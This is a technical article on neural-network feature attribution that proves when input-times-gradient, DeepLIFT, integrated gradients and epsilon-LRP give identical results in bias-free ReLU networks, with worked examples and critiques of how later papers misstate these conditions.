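# DeepLIFT, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients: when they give the same answer, and what their agreement shows

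## The three attribution methods and how each is computed

A feature attribution gives each input of a predictive model a number for how much that input contributed to a chosen output. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the output might be the score for "camera". For a model of gene regulation, the inputs encode the letters of a DNA sequence. Engineers and scientists use attributions to find out what a prediction depended on, and many methods exist. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists 56 papers that each introduced one. Input-times-gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were developed in 2016 and 2017. Each reuses backpropagation, the procedure that computes a network's derivatives during training, and all three return identical numbers in one class of networks.

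### The network and the score to explain

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs xᵢ of the layer below by weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant. The constant is the unit's additive bias, b, and the total is its pre-activation, z. A fixed nonlinear function f then turns z into the unit's output:

zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ,  xⱼ = f(zⱼ)

One common f is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped alternatives that level off at both ends. The convolutional layers in many image networks also fit this description, because a convolution is a weighted sum whose weights repeat across the image.

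A classifier computes one score per class, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities that add up to one. An attribution explains a single number, usually the score of one class before the softmax. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the first DeepLIFT paper, shows why with the sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of the softmax. The output σ(x₁ + x₂) is 0.5 when both inputs are zero. When x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the output is almost 1, and x₁ gets credit for the whole increase of about 0.5. When both inputs are 100, the output is still almost 1, so they share the same increase and the credit for x₁ drops to about 0.25, only because x₂ also raised the sum. If the attribution explains the sum before the sigmoid instead, x₁ contributes 100 in both cases.

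The pre-softmax score can also mislead, because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A feature that raises all the scores equally can therefore get a large attribution without affecting the prediction. The second DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), corrects for this by subtracting from each contribution its average over all classes. The first paper on integrated gradients, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), explains the softmax probability instead. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice between score and probability as still debated. Below, S(x) is the pre-softmax score of the chosen class.

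### Baseline, completeness and faithfulness

A contribution is always measured relative to a baseline, x′, which is an input that represents the absence of information. The DeepLIFT papers call it the reference. For images, it is often a black picture, all zeros. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used the expected frequencies of the four letters.

The choice of baseline can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes ½ to each input. With the baseline (1, 0), it attributes 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, since only the second differs from its baseline value. Both results are correct, but each is relative to a different baseline.

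An attribution R is complete if its entries add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

Completeness fixes the total and, beyond that, very little. A rule that handed the entire difference to one arbitrary pixel would be complete too.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the network computes, but it has a definite meaning only for a specific test. One such test is ablation, which sets a feature to its baseline value and measures how the output changes. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have given incompatible results about which method is the most faithful.

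### Input-times-gradient

The simplest of the three methods multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ, with the derivative taken at x

A forward pass computes the score and stores every pre-activation z. A backward pass runs from the score to the inputs, multiplying by the weight at each connection and by f′(z) at each nonlinearity, and summing over all paths to each input. At a ReLU, f′(z) is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all inputs. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on tabular data, still computes the method in this form, matching the version in the Captum software library.

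The derivative alone measures how fast the score changes when a feature moves slightly, not how much of the feature is present. Multiplying it by the input gives an estimate of what the feature's presence adds to the score. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order Taylor approximation, which extends the slope at x in a straight line to an input of zero and takes the resulting change in score. Input-times-gradient therefore has a built-in baseline of zero, which the user never has to choose.

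Straight-line extrapolation fails when the slope at x is untypical of the route from zero. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper illustrates this with a small network that amounts to

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). At (1, 1) the pre-activation is −1, so the ReLU is off and both derivatives are zero. Because of this saturation, input-times-gradient assigns 0 to both features, even though the output rose from 0 to 1. Ablating the features one at a time also gives each of them 0, because either one alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

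A bias can cause the opposite error, an attribution that is too large. For a single unit, ReLU(x − 10), the output, derivative and attribution are all zero at x = 9.9. At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1 and the derivative is 1, so input-times-gradient gives x a contribution of 10.1, which is 101 times the output. This breaks completeness, as did the previous example, where the attribution missed the whole change in output.

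Saturation is also common in trained networks. Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and gradually brightened each one from black to full intensity while recording the output of Inception, a 22-layer image classifier. The top class's probability levelled off for every image, in most cases at about a fifth of full brightness. The pre-softmax scores flattened too, so the softmax was not the only cause.

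### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT replaces slopes with ratios of finite changes. The user picks a baseline input x′ and runs it through the network to get each unit's reference activation. A second forward pass, on the actual input, gives each unit's actual activation. A unit's Δ is its actual activation minus its reference activation, and the rest of the method uses only these differences.

Between any unit x and a later unit t, Shrikumar and colleagues define a multiplier, the contribution of x to the change in t divided by the change in x:

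m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

A derivative has the same form for infinitesimal changes. Multipliers also combine as derivatives do. If the inputs xᵢ feed a layer of units yⱼ, and those feed t, then

m(xᵢ→t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→t)

This chain rule lets one backward pass compute the multipliers for all the inputs. Each input's attribution is its multiplier times its difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

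For weighted sums the Linear rule sets it to the weight. The additive bias is the same in both forward passes, so it cancels from the difference and receives no share of the credit. For a nonlinearity the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in output over the change in input:

m = [f(z) − f(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰)

Here z⁰ is the pre-activation under the baseline. When z and z⁰ are so close that the division becomes unstable, the ordinary derivative takes the ratio's place. (The 2017 paper adds an alternative, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately; "DeepLIFT" below means the Rescale version.)

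In the saturated network, the pre-activation is 1 at the baseline (0, 0) and −1 at the input (1, 1), so the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = ½, whereas its derivative at the input is 0. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each input's multiplier is (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½. Each input rises by 1, so each contributes ½, and the contributions add up to the full rise of 1 in the network's output. In the threshold example, the pre-activation rises from −10 to 0.1 and the output from 0 to 0.1. The multiplier is 0.1/10.1 and the contribution is 0.1, so the contribution no longer jumps at the threshold.

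*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) proved that DeepLIFT is ordinary backpropagation with the Rescale ratio in place of each nonlinearity's derivative, f′(z). DeepLIFT therefore takes one backward pass, plus a forward pass on the baseline, whose results can be reused for many inputs. The substitution covers only nonlinearities with a single input. For operations such as max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, Ancona et al. kept the ordinary gradient, as the public DeepLIFT code did at the time.

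### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients keeps true derivatives but takes them at many points. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to x, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The network receives the baseline at α = 0, the actual input at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. With a black baseline, the blend is a dimmed copy of the photograph. The idea followed from the saturation experiment, because if the score rises mostly at low brightness, the informative derivatives are there. In one photograph of a camera, the pixels with the largest derivatives at full brightness lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it, while at low brightness they lay on the camera. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the regions to the left and above, the probability of "reflex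 camera" rose from 0.9938 to 0.9966.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The derivatives along the path, each multiplied by the change in its input, add up to the total change in S. Economists already knew the same formula as the Aumann–Shapley rule, which divides the cost of a shared project among its participants.

For the saturated network with a zero baseline, the blend at α is (α, α). The ReLU stays on until α = ½, so each derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each derivative therefore averages ½, and each input gets an attribution of ½, the same as with DeepLIFT.

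A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which gave the method its standard form, reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference. The paper uses 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation system and recommends checking the total every time. This check is useful even for toy functions. With 50 equal steps and the gradient taken at the far end of each, the total for the saturated network is 0.96 instead of 1. The relative error is much larger for the threshold unit at x = 10.1. Only the last of the 50 points lies beyond the threshold, so the attribution is 0.202, about double the true 0.1.

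Current work uses step counts within or below that range. *AGOP-IxG* uses 50 steps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting neural weather and climate models, trades accuracy for speed. With four steps, its completeness gap sometimes exceeded 5%.

Shrikumar and colleagues objected that integrated gradients needs extra computation to approximate its integral well. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that DeepLIFT's result depends on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes. Two networks with the same output for every possible input can receive different DeepLIFT attributions, but they receive the same attributions from integrated gradients, which uses only the derivatives of the overall function. The two methods generally give different numbers because they multiply and average in a different order. Integrated gradients multiplies derivatives through the layers at each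 point of the path and then averages the products, while DeepLIFT averages first, one nonlinearity at a time, and then multiplies the averages.

### Epsilon-LRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation is slightly older than the other methods and matters here because the first published proof of their agreement passes through it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output score, call it the relevance of the output unit, and pass it down layer by layer. Under the epsilon rule, each unit j divides its relevance rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to their weighted values:

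rᵢ = Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ xᵢ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ))] × rⱼ

The small number ε prevents division by zero. In this report, epsilon-LRP always means the version whose denominator contains the full pre-activation zⱼ, including the additive bias. If ε is negligible, the inputs of unit j together receive the fraction 1 − bⱼ/zⱼ of its relevance, and the rest goes to the bias. Shrikumar and colleagues assumed this convention when they showed in 2016 that LRP reduces to input-times-gradient. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved the same result for networks of ReLU and max-pooling units by treating each bias as an extra input with the constant value 1.

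### All methods on a linear model

Ancona and colleagues use a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two sums invested today:

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂

Let x₁ be $100,000 and x₂ be $1,000, so that C is $115,000, and take zero as the baseline.

| Method | What multiplies each input | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | the derivatives, 1.05 and 10 | $105,000 | $10,000 |
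| DeepLIFT | the multipliers, which equal the weights | $105,000 | $10,000 |
| Integrated gradients | the average derivatives, constant along the path | $105,000 | $10,000 |

Epsilon-LRP, with ε negligible, splits the $115,000 in the ratio 105 to 10, which gives the same figures of $105,000 and $10,000. The derivatives alone would rank the investments in the opposite order, because they measure how much an additional dollar in each investment would earn rather than how much each investment contributed to the total.

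Adding a bias, say a fixed $500, changes none of these entries, because it raises the output by the same amount at the baseline and at the input and leaves every derivative unchanged. Agreement on a linear model is close to unavoidable. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that on such a model, any attribution that is complete, linear in the model and sensitive, in that paper's sense, reduces to input-times-gradient. The methods can differ only if the network has a nonlinearity whose slope changes between the baseline and the input.

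## Proof that the three methods coincide in a ReLU network without biases

Input-times-gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree in a ReLU network without additive biases because no ReLU switches on the straight line from the all-zeros baseline to an input. Every pre-activation starts at zero and changes in proportion to the distance from the baseline, so it keeps the same sign along the line. The derivatives of the score are therefore constant along each such line, although the network is nonlinear and they differ between regions of the input space where different ReLUs are on.

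A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output is enough to follow each step:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

F = ReLU(3h₁ − h₂ + 5h₃)

At the input (3, 1), the hidden pre-activations are 2, 4 and −2, so h₁ = 2, h₂ = 4 and h₃ = 0. The output's pre-activation is 6 − 4 + 0 = 2, so F = 2. A linear function with no constant term that equals 2 at (3, 1) would equal −2 at (−3, −1), but F equals 10 there.

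### One sum over paths

The derivative that backpropagation computes is a sum over all paths from an input to the output, in which each path contributes the product of its weights and slopes. Ancona and colleagues keep this sum but allow any function g(z) in place of the slope f′(z):

∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths from i to S of (product of the weights) × (product of g(z) at the nonlinearities)

The formula covers fully connected, convolutional and recurrent layers, provided that no unit multiplies two signals together. A missing connection counts as a weight of zero. Input-times-gradient, DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP then differ only in g and in the factor outside the sum:

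| Method | g(z) | The sum is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | f′(z) | xᵢ |
| Epsilon-LRP | f(z)/z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT | [f(z) − f(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰) | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |

Integrated gradients has no row of its own, because it computes the sum for f′(z) at many inputs and averages the results.

The input-times-gradient row is the method's definition. The DeepLIFT row follows from the multiplier rules given earlier, which match backpropagation except that the Rescale ratio replaces the derivative at each nonlinearity.

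Epsilon-LRP looks less like a derivative, since it splits up a quantity of relevance instead of multiplying slopes. Ancona and colleagues argue by induction from the output downwards, with ε small enough to ignore. The output unit c starts with relevance f(z_c). An input j to that unit receives the fraction w_cj xⱼ / z_c of it, which equals xⱼ × w_cj × f(z_c)/z_c. That is the activation of j times a one-step path sum with g(z) = f(z)/z. Now suppose that every unit i in some layer has relevance xᵢ × Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is the path sum from i to the output. A unit j in the layer below receives

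rⱼ = Σᵢ (wᵢⱼ xⱼ / zᵢ) × xᵢ Mᵢ = xⱼ × Σᵢ wᵢⱼ × (xᵢ / zᵢ) × Mᵢ

Because xᵢ = f(zᵢ), the factor xᵢ/zᵢ equals f(zᵢ)/zᵢ, and the sum on the right is the path sum from j. We repeat the same step until we reach the inputs.

The example has six paths. The paths from x₁ through h₁, h₂ and h₃ have weight products 3, −1 and −5, and those from x₂ have −3, −1 and 5. At (3, 1), the ReLUs of h₁, h₂ and F have slope 1 and the ReLU of h₃ has slope 0, so the paths through h₃ contribute nothing. The derivatives are therefore 3 − 1 = 2 for x₁ and −3 − 1 = −4 for x₂. Multiplying them by the inputs 3 and 1 gives the input-times-gradient attribution, (6, −4).

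### DeepLIFT equals epsilon-LRP

With zero as the baseline and no biases, every weighted sum in the first layer is zero at the baseline. If f(0) = 0, every first-layer unit then outputs zero, so the second layer also receives only zeros, and so on to the top. Every reference pre-activation z⁰ is zero, and so is every f(z⁰). DeepLIFT's ratio becomes

[f(z) − 0] / (z − 0) = f(z)/z

and its outside factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ becomes xᵢ. The two methods now use the same formula. Nothing in this step requires a ReLU, and it holds equally for tanh.

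In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues wrote that DeepLIFT and LRP give similar results when all biases and reference inputs are zero, and that DeepLIFT's use of multipliers avoids the numerical problems LRP has with small denominators. Ancona and colleagues later strengthened this similarity to an exact equality in the second half of their Proposition 3.

In the example, epsilon-LRP starts with a relevance of 2 at F. The weighted inputs to F are 6, −4 and 0, which sum to 2, so h₁ receives 6, h₂ receives −4 and h₃ receives 0. The 6 at h₁ splits in the ratio 3 to −1, which sends 9 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. The −4 at h₂ splits in the ratio 3 to 1, which sends −3 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The totals are 6 for x₁ and −4 for x₂. DeepLIFT's multipliers at the four ReLUs are 2/2, 4/4, 0/(−2) and 2/2, which equal the slopes 1, 1, 0 and 1 that input-times-gradient used.

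### Epsilon-LRP equals input-times-gradient, with or without biases

For a ReLU, f(z)/z is z/z = 1 when z is positive and 0/z = 0 when z is negative, the same values as f′(z). Epsilon-LRP and input-times-gradient therefore have the same g at every unit, which proves the first half of Proposition 3. The argument uses no baseline. It also holds with nonzero biases, because the denominator is the full pre-activation z, including the bias.

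This half of the proof is older than the path formula. Shrikumar and colleagues wrote out the relevance that passes through two successive layers and observed that the activation between them cancels, because the first layer's rule divides by it and the second layer's rule multiplies by it. Repeating this over all layers leaves only the input, the weights along active paths, and the starting relevance divided by the top activation. If the starting relevance equals the top activation, that last factor is 1 and the result is input times gradient.

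Kindermans and colleagues reached the same result by induction. They represented the biases as a constant input, which receives the missing credit. For example, the threshold unit ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0.1 at x = 10.1. Epsilon-LRP gives x the fraction 10.1/0.1 of that output, which is 10.1, the same as input-times-gradient. It gives the constant input −10. The two sum to the output, so the decomposition is complete once the bias has its own entry. *Playing the network backward* (2026), a recent account of LRP, likewise describes relevance as conserved from layer to layer except for the share that biases and stabilisers absorb.

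The stabiliser ε is the second source of disagreement. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the equality with input-times-gradient fails when ε is not zero, and expresses the change as a softened on-off step at each ReLU. For a positive pre-activation z, the slope becomes z/(z + ε) instead of 1. In the example, ε = 0.01 changes (6, −4) to about (5.93, −3.96). The difference is small here because the pre-activations, 2 and 4, are much larger than ε. It grows when they are close to ε, and it compounds from layer to layer.

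Shrikumar and colleagues stated their result for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad. Their proof treats only the ReLU at this step. The exact requirement is that f(z)/z = f′(z) for every nonzero z. This holds only for functions that follow one straight line through the origin for positive z and another, possibly different, for negative z. A unit that clips its pre-activation to the range from −1 to 1 is piecewise linear but fails the requirement, since at z = 2 the ratio f(z)/z is ½ and the derivative is 0.

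By Proposition 3, DeepLIFT equals epsilon-LRP when the network has no biases and the baseline is zero, and epsilon-LRP equals input-times-gradient when the nonlinearities are ReLUs. So DeepLIFT equals input-times-gradient in a bias-free ReLU network with a zero baseline. This can also be shown without LRP, since for a ReLU with z⁰ = 0 the Rescale ratio is f(z)/z, which equals f′(z).

### Integrated gradients, by scaling the input

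Ancona and colleagues proved that integrated gradients gives the same attributions as the other methods on linear models, but they did not extend the proof to bias-free ReLU networks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved the general result in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. They wanted to use integrated gradients during training, where hundreds of gradient evaluations per example require too much computation, so they looked for networks in which one evaluation gives the exact integral.

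Their argument starts from what happens when all inputs are multiplied by a positive number α. Without biases, the first layer's pre-activations are multiplied by α too. A positive factor changes no signs, so the same ReLUs are on, and each active unit's output is α times what it was. The second layer receives inputs that are all α times larger and behaves in the same way. At the top,

S(αx) = α S(x) for every α > 0

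which makes S positively homogeneous of degree 1. A derivative in a ReLU network is a sum of weight products over the active paths, and the active paths at αx are the active paths at x. The derivative is therefore the same at every point of the line from zero to x, apart from the zero point itself. Integrated gradients averages a constant, gets that constant back, and multiplies it by xᵢ − 0. The result is input-times-gradient.

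In the example, the inputs along the line are (3α, α). The hidden pre-activations are 2α, 4α and −2α, and the output pre-activation is 2α. The derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs are 2 and −4 for every positive α, so integrated gradients gives (6, −4), as the other two methods do.

Proposition 3.2 of Hesse and colleagues covers every degree k ≥ 1. If S(αx) = αᵏ S(x), differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives

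α × ∂S/∂xᵢ (αx) = αᵏ × ∂S/∂xᵢ (x)

so the derivative at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the derivative at x. The average of αᵏ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/k. Hence

integrated gradients for input i = (1/k) × xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ (x)

The derivative may not exist at the zero input, so Hesse and colleagues start the integral slightly above zero and let the starting point approach zero.

The factor 1/k matters whenever a network multiplies signals. The product x₁x₂ from the earlier baseline example has degree 2, so at (1, 1) input-times-gradient attributes 1 to each input, twice the ½ that integrated gradients gives with a zero baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) corrects the same doubling in the gated layers of language models, which multiply two weighted sums, by dividing the gradient by 2 at each such product to restore completeness.

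When the degree is 2, DeepLIFT can match integrated gradients but differ from input-times-gradient. Suppose a final unit squares the example's output, so that the score at (3, 1) is 4. The derivative of the squaring unit at 2 is 4, so input-times-gradient gives 4 × (6, −4) = (24, −16), which adds up to 8. The Rescale ratio is (4 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 2, so DeepLIFT gives (12, −8). Integrated gradients gives half of (24, −16), which is also (12, −8). The agreement of all three methods in ReLU networks therefore depends on the degree being 1.

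Many standard image classifiers are homogeneous of degree 1 once their biases are removed. Hesse and colleagues list AlexNet, VGG and a variant of ResNet, whose skip connections carry a layer's input forward unchanged. A skip connection is equivalent to a set of weights equal to 1, so it preserves the scaling. The softmax does not preserve it, so the proof explains the score before the softmax. Hesse and colleagues also trained such bias-free networks and measured how closely the methods matched.

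### Completeness from Euler's theorem

Integrated gradients is complete by construction, so input-times-gradient must be complete wherever the two are equal. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives the same conclusion without any integral. Start from S(ax) = aᵏ S(x), differentiate with respect to the scaling factor a, and set a to 1:

Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ = k S(x)

The left side is the sum of the input-times-gradient attributions. In a bias-free ReLU network, k = 1, and S(0) = 0 because an all-zero input produces zeros in every layer. The attributions therefore add up to S(x) − S(0), which is completeness relative to the zero baseline. In the example, the attributions 6 and −4 add up to the output, 2.

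The theorem usually assumes a differentiable function, but ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) states that the theorem extends to non-differentiable functions under further technical conditions, which ReLU networks meet. *Homogeneous Artificial Neural Network* (2023) proves a version for functions of locally bounded steepness, in which the identity holds at almost every input. It also proves the converse, that a function satisfying the identity almost everywhere is homogeneous of that degree. Input-times-gradient is therefore complete relative to the zero baseline exactly when S(x) − S(0) is homogeneous of degree 1. This is true of linear models and all bias-free ReLU networks. A bias added only to the output score doesn't affect completeness, because subtracting S(0) removes it.

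Homogeneity also determines how attributions change with contrast. Doubling the example's input to (6, 2) doubles the output to 4 and the attributions to (12, −8). Hesse and colleagues consider this property desirable in its own right, because a user can predict how dimming an image will change its explanation.

### Pre-activations of exactly zero

At a pre-activation of exactly zero, a ReLU has no derivative. Software has to pick a value there and normally picks 0.

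All the pre-activations are zero at the baseline. This does not affect the integral, because a single point has no length, but it can affect a numerical approximation. If we use 50 equal steps and take the gradient at the start of each, the first gradient is evaluated at the baseline and is zero, so the example's attributions shrink to (5.88, −3.92). If we take the gradient at the end of each step instead, one step is enough to get the exact answer.

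A zero at the actual input is more awkward. If a pre-activation is zero at x, it is zero at αx for every α, and the whole line from the baseline runs along the kink. Take the function

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

at (1, 1). The function is simply x₁ − x₂, and its true derivatives are 1 and −1, so the correct attribution is (1, −1) for both input-times-gradient and integrated gradients. Backpropagation with slope 0 at both kinks returns (0, 0), at the input and everywhere on the line. With slope 1 it would return (2, −2). DeepLIFT faces the ratio 0/0 and falls back on the ordinary derivative, so it inherits whichever value the software chose. The computed attributions still agree with one another, but the number they agree on depends on an arbitrary setting. The two inputs' attributions always add up to zero, because the weighted inputs of each ReLU add up to zero and any slope times zero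 is zero.

Exact zeros are common in practice, since a bias-free convolutional network produces them wherever an image is completely black. The choice of slope has no effect there, because an input of zero receives an attribution of zero whatever the slope. The same holds in later layers when a unit's pre-activation is zero because all its inputs are zero. The choice matters only where nonzero terms cancel exactly, as 1 − 1 did above.

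### Leaky ReLU and max-pooling

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small slope such as 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. For negative z, f(z)/z and f′(z) both equal 0.1, so each step of the proof still holds. The proof also holds for the parametric ReLU, which learns its negative slope during training. Hesse and colleagues prove the scaling property for any activation made of two straight pieces that meet at the origin.

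If we replace the example's four ReLUs with leaky ReLUs of slope 0.1, h₃ is −0.2 at (3, 1), and the output falls to 6 − 4 − 1 = 1. The derivatives are 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and −3 − 1 + 0.5 = −3.5. All three methods give (4.5, −3.5), which adds up to the output of 1.

With max-pooling, scaling all the pooled values by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. The same value is therefore selected at every point on the line from zero, and integrated gradients again averages a constant. For LRP, both Shrikumar and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues assign all of the relevance to the largest value, as the gradient does. For DeepLIFT, Ancona and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient, while the first DeepLIFT paper multiplies by the change in the maximum divided by the change in the selected value. With zero reference activations these two changes are equal, so both versions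 give a multiplier of 1. A tie between two nonzero maxima creates a kink like the ones above, and the attribution then depends on which value the software selects.

One option in current software breaks the equality. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes an R package that can treat max-pooling as average pooling in DeepLIFT's backward pass. The option exists because the position of the maximum in a pooling window generally differs between the baseline and the input. With the option on, values other than the maximum also receive attribution, and the results no longer match input-times-gradient.

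### Which equality needs which condition

| Equality | Nonlinearities | Additive biases | Baseline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-LRP = input-times-gradient | ReLU or leaky ReLU | allowed, if the denominator includes them and ε is negligible | none to choose | Shrikumar and colleagues; Kindermans and colleagues; Ancona and colleagues |
| DeepLIFT = epsilon-LRP | any with f(0) = 0 | none | zero | Ancona and colleagues |
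| DeepLIFT = input-times-gradient | ReLU or leaky ReLU | none | zero | the two rows above combined |
| Integrated gradients = input-times-gradient | ReLU or leaky ReLU | none | zero | Hesse and colleagues |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary: some networks satisfy an equality without them, as in the earlier example of a bias on the output score. Max-pooling is compatible with every row if the backward pass sends the entire signal to the largest input in each pool.

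### How later texts lose the conditions

Some later papers restate the results accurately. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) states that epsilon-LRP equals input-times-gradient for ReLU networks when the denominator includes the bias, with no further restriction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites Ancona and colleagues for ReLU networks with a zero baseline and no biases. These conditions are right for DeepLIFT but stricter than necessary for epsilon-LRP.

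Koenen and Wright omit two conditions when they credit Ancona and colleagues with showing that DeepLIFT coincides with input-times-gradient, and with LRP, whenever the baseline is zero and the activations cross the origin. Proposition 3 requires a network with no additive biases for DeepLIFT to match LRP, and ReLUs for LRP to match input-times-gradient. The unit ReLU(x − 10) meets both of the conditions they state, but at x = 10.1 DeepLIFT attributes 0.1 to the input, while input-times-gradient and epsilon-LRP attribute 10.1. A bias-free tanh unit also meets them, and there DeepLIFT and input-times-gradient generally differ. Koenen and Wright themselves explain that DeepLIFT removes the bias by taking differences from the baseline, whereas LRP lets the bias absorb relevance. The omission matters in practice because innsight uses the Rescale rule and a baseline of zeros by default. Someone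 who relies on Koenen and Wright's statement could run DeepLIFT and input-times-gradient on an ordinary trained network, see different numbers, and suspect a bug.

Sarpong and Commey make a different error in their July 2026 survey of attribution methods, which states in the text and in a table that input-times-gradient is complete only if the model is linear. The example refutes this, because F is not linear but its attributions add up to the output at (3, 1) and, by Euler's theorem, wherever F is differentiable. The claim also contradicts two other statements in the survey, that epsilon-LRP equals input-times-gradient on bias-free ReLU networks and that LRP is complete because it conserves relevance. Together they imply that input-times-gradient is complete on a large class of nonlinear models.

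Sarpong and Commey write in their survey that LRP's equality with input-times-gradient fails when biases are present, and they cite Ancona and colleagues for this. The warning is correct for the LRP rule printed in the survey, which leaves the bias out of the denominator. For the unit ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, that rule gives an attribution of (10.1/10.1) × 0.1 = 0.1, whereas input-times-gradient gives 10.1. Ancona and colleagues include the bias in the denominator, and their proposition holds with biases of any size. Both rules are called epsilon-LRP, so two papers can correctly report opposite results for the same network.

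The survey also credits Ancona and colleagues with a theorem that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients coincide in the limit of small input increments, but their paper has no such theorem. They describe DeepLIFT as a one-step approximation of integrated gradients, warn that the chain rule does not hold in general for average gradients, and support the approximation with experiments.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* gives the loosest restatement, that integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and similar methods "behave like" input-times-gradient in deep ReLU networks, and mentions neither biases nor the baseline. It offers its own theorem in support. The theorem covers smooth functions on inputs between 0 and 1, and any attribution that is complete, linear in the model, sensitive in the paper's sense, and stable under small changes to the model. Such an attribution differs from the gradient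 times the distance to the baseline by at most L × d × M/2, where d is the number of inputs, L measures how strongly the attribution responds to changes in the model, and M is the largest curvature of the function.

A ReLU has no finite curvature at its kink, so the paper proposes to smooth the network slightly and let the smoothing shrink to zero. But as the smoothing shrinks, M grows without limit, and the bound no longer limits the gap between the methods. This gap can be large even within the theorem's input range. For the threshold unit ReLU(x − 0.99) at x = 1, with a zero baseline, every complete method attributes 0.01 to the input, while input-times-gradient attributes 1.

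## How biases, the choice of zero and other nonlinearities separate the methods

Outside bias-free ReLU networks, input-times-gradient usually gives different numbers from DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. For the threshold unit ReLU(x − 10), for example, input-times-gradient jumps from 0 to about 10 as x passes 10, while DeepLIFT rises continuously from 0. Integrated gradients agrees with DeepLIFT here because both satisfy completeness: their attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline, so a single input receives all of that change.

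The jump is as large as the bias, and the gap stays at 10 for every x above the threshold. The gap therefore matters most for units that are barely active. At x = 20 the two attributions are 20 and 10, and at x = 1,000 they are 1,000 and 990.

### The size of the gap in a ReLU network

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved an identity that accounts for the gap in any ReLU network:

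S(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂S/∂bⱼ

The first sum is the total of the input-times-gradient attributions. The second adds up every additive bias in the network times the derivative of the score with respect to that bias. The identity is known as FullGrad, after the method that Srinivas and Fleuret built on it. Their proof, like the earlier one for LRP, treats each bias as the weight on a constant input. Euler's theorem then applies, and each constant input contributes one term of the second sum.

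At (2, 1), the pre-activation and output of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) are both 2. Both input derivatives are 1, so input-times-gradient gives (2, 1), which adds up to 3. Adding the bias times its derivative, −1 × 1 = −1, gives the output, 2.

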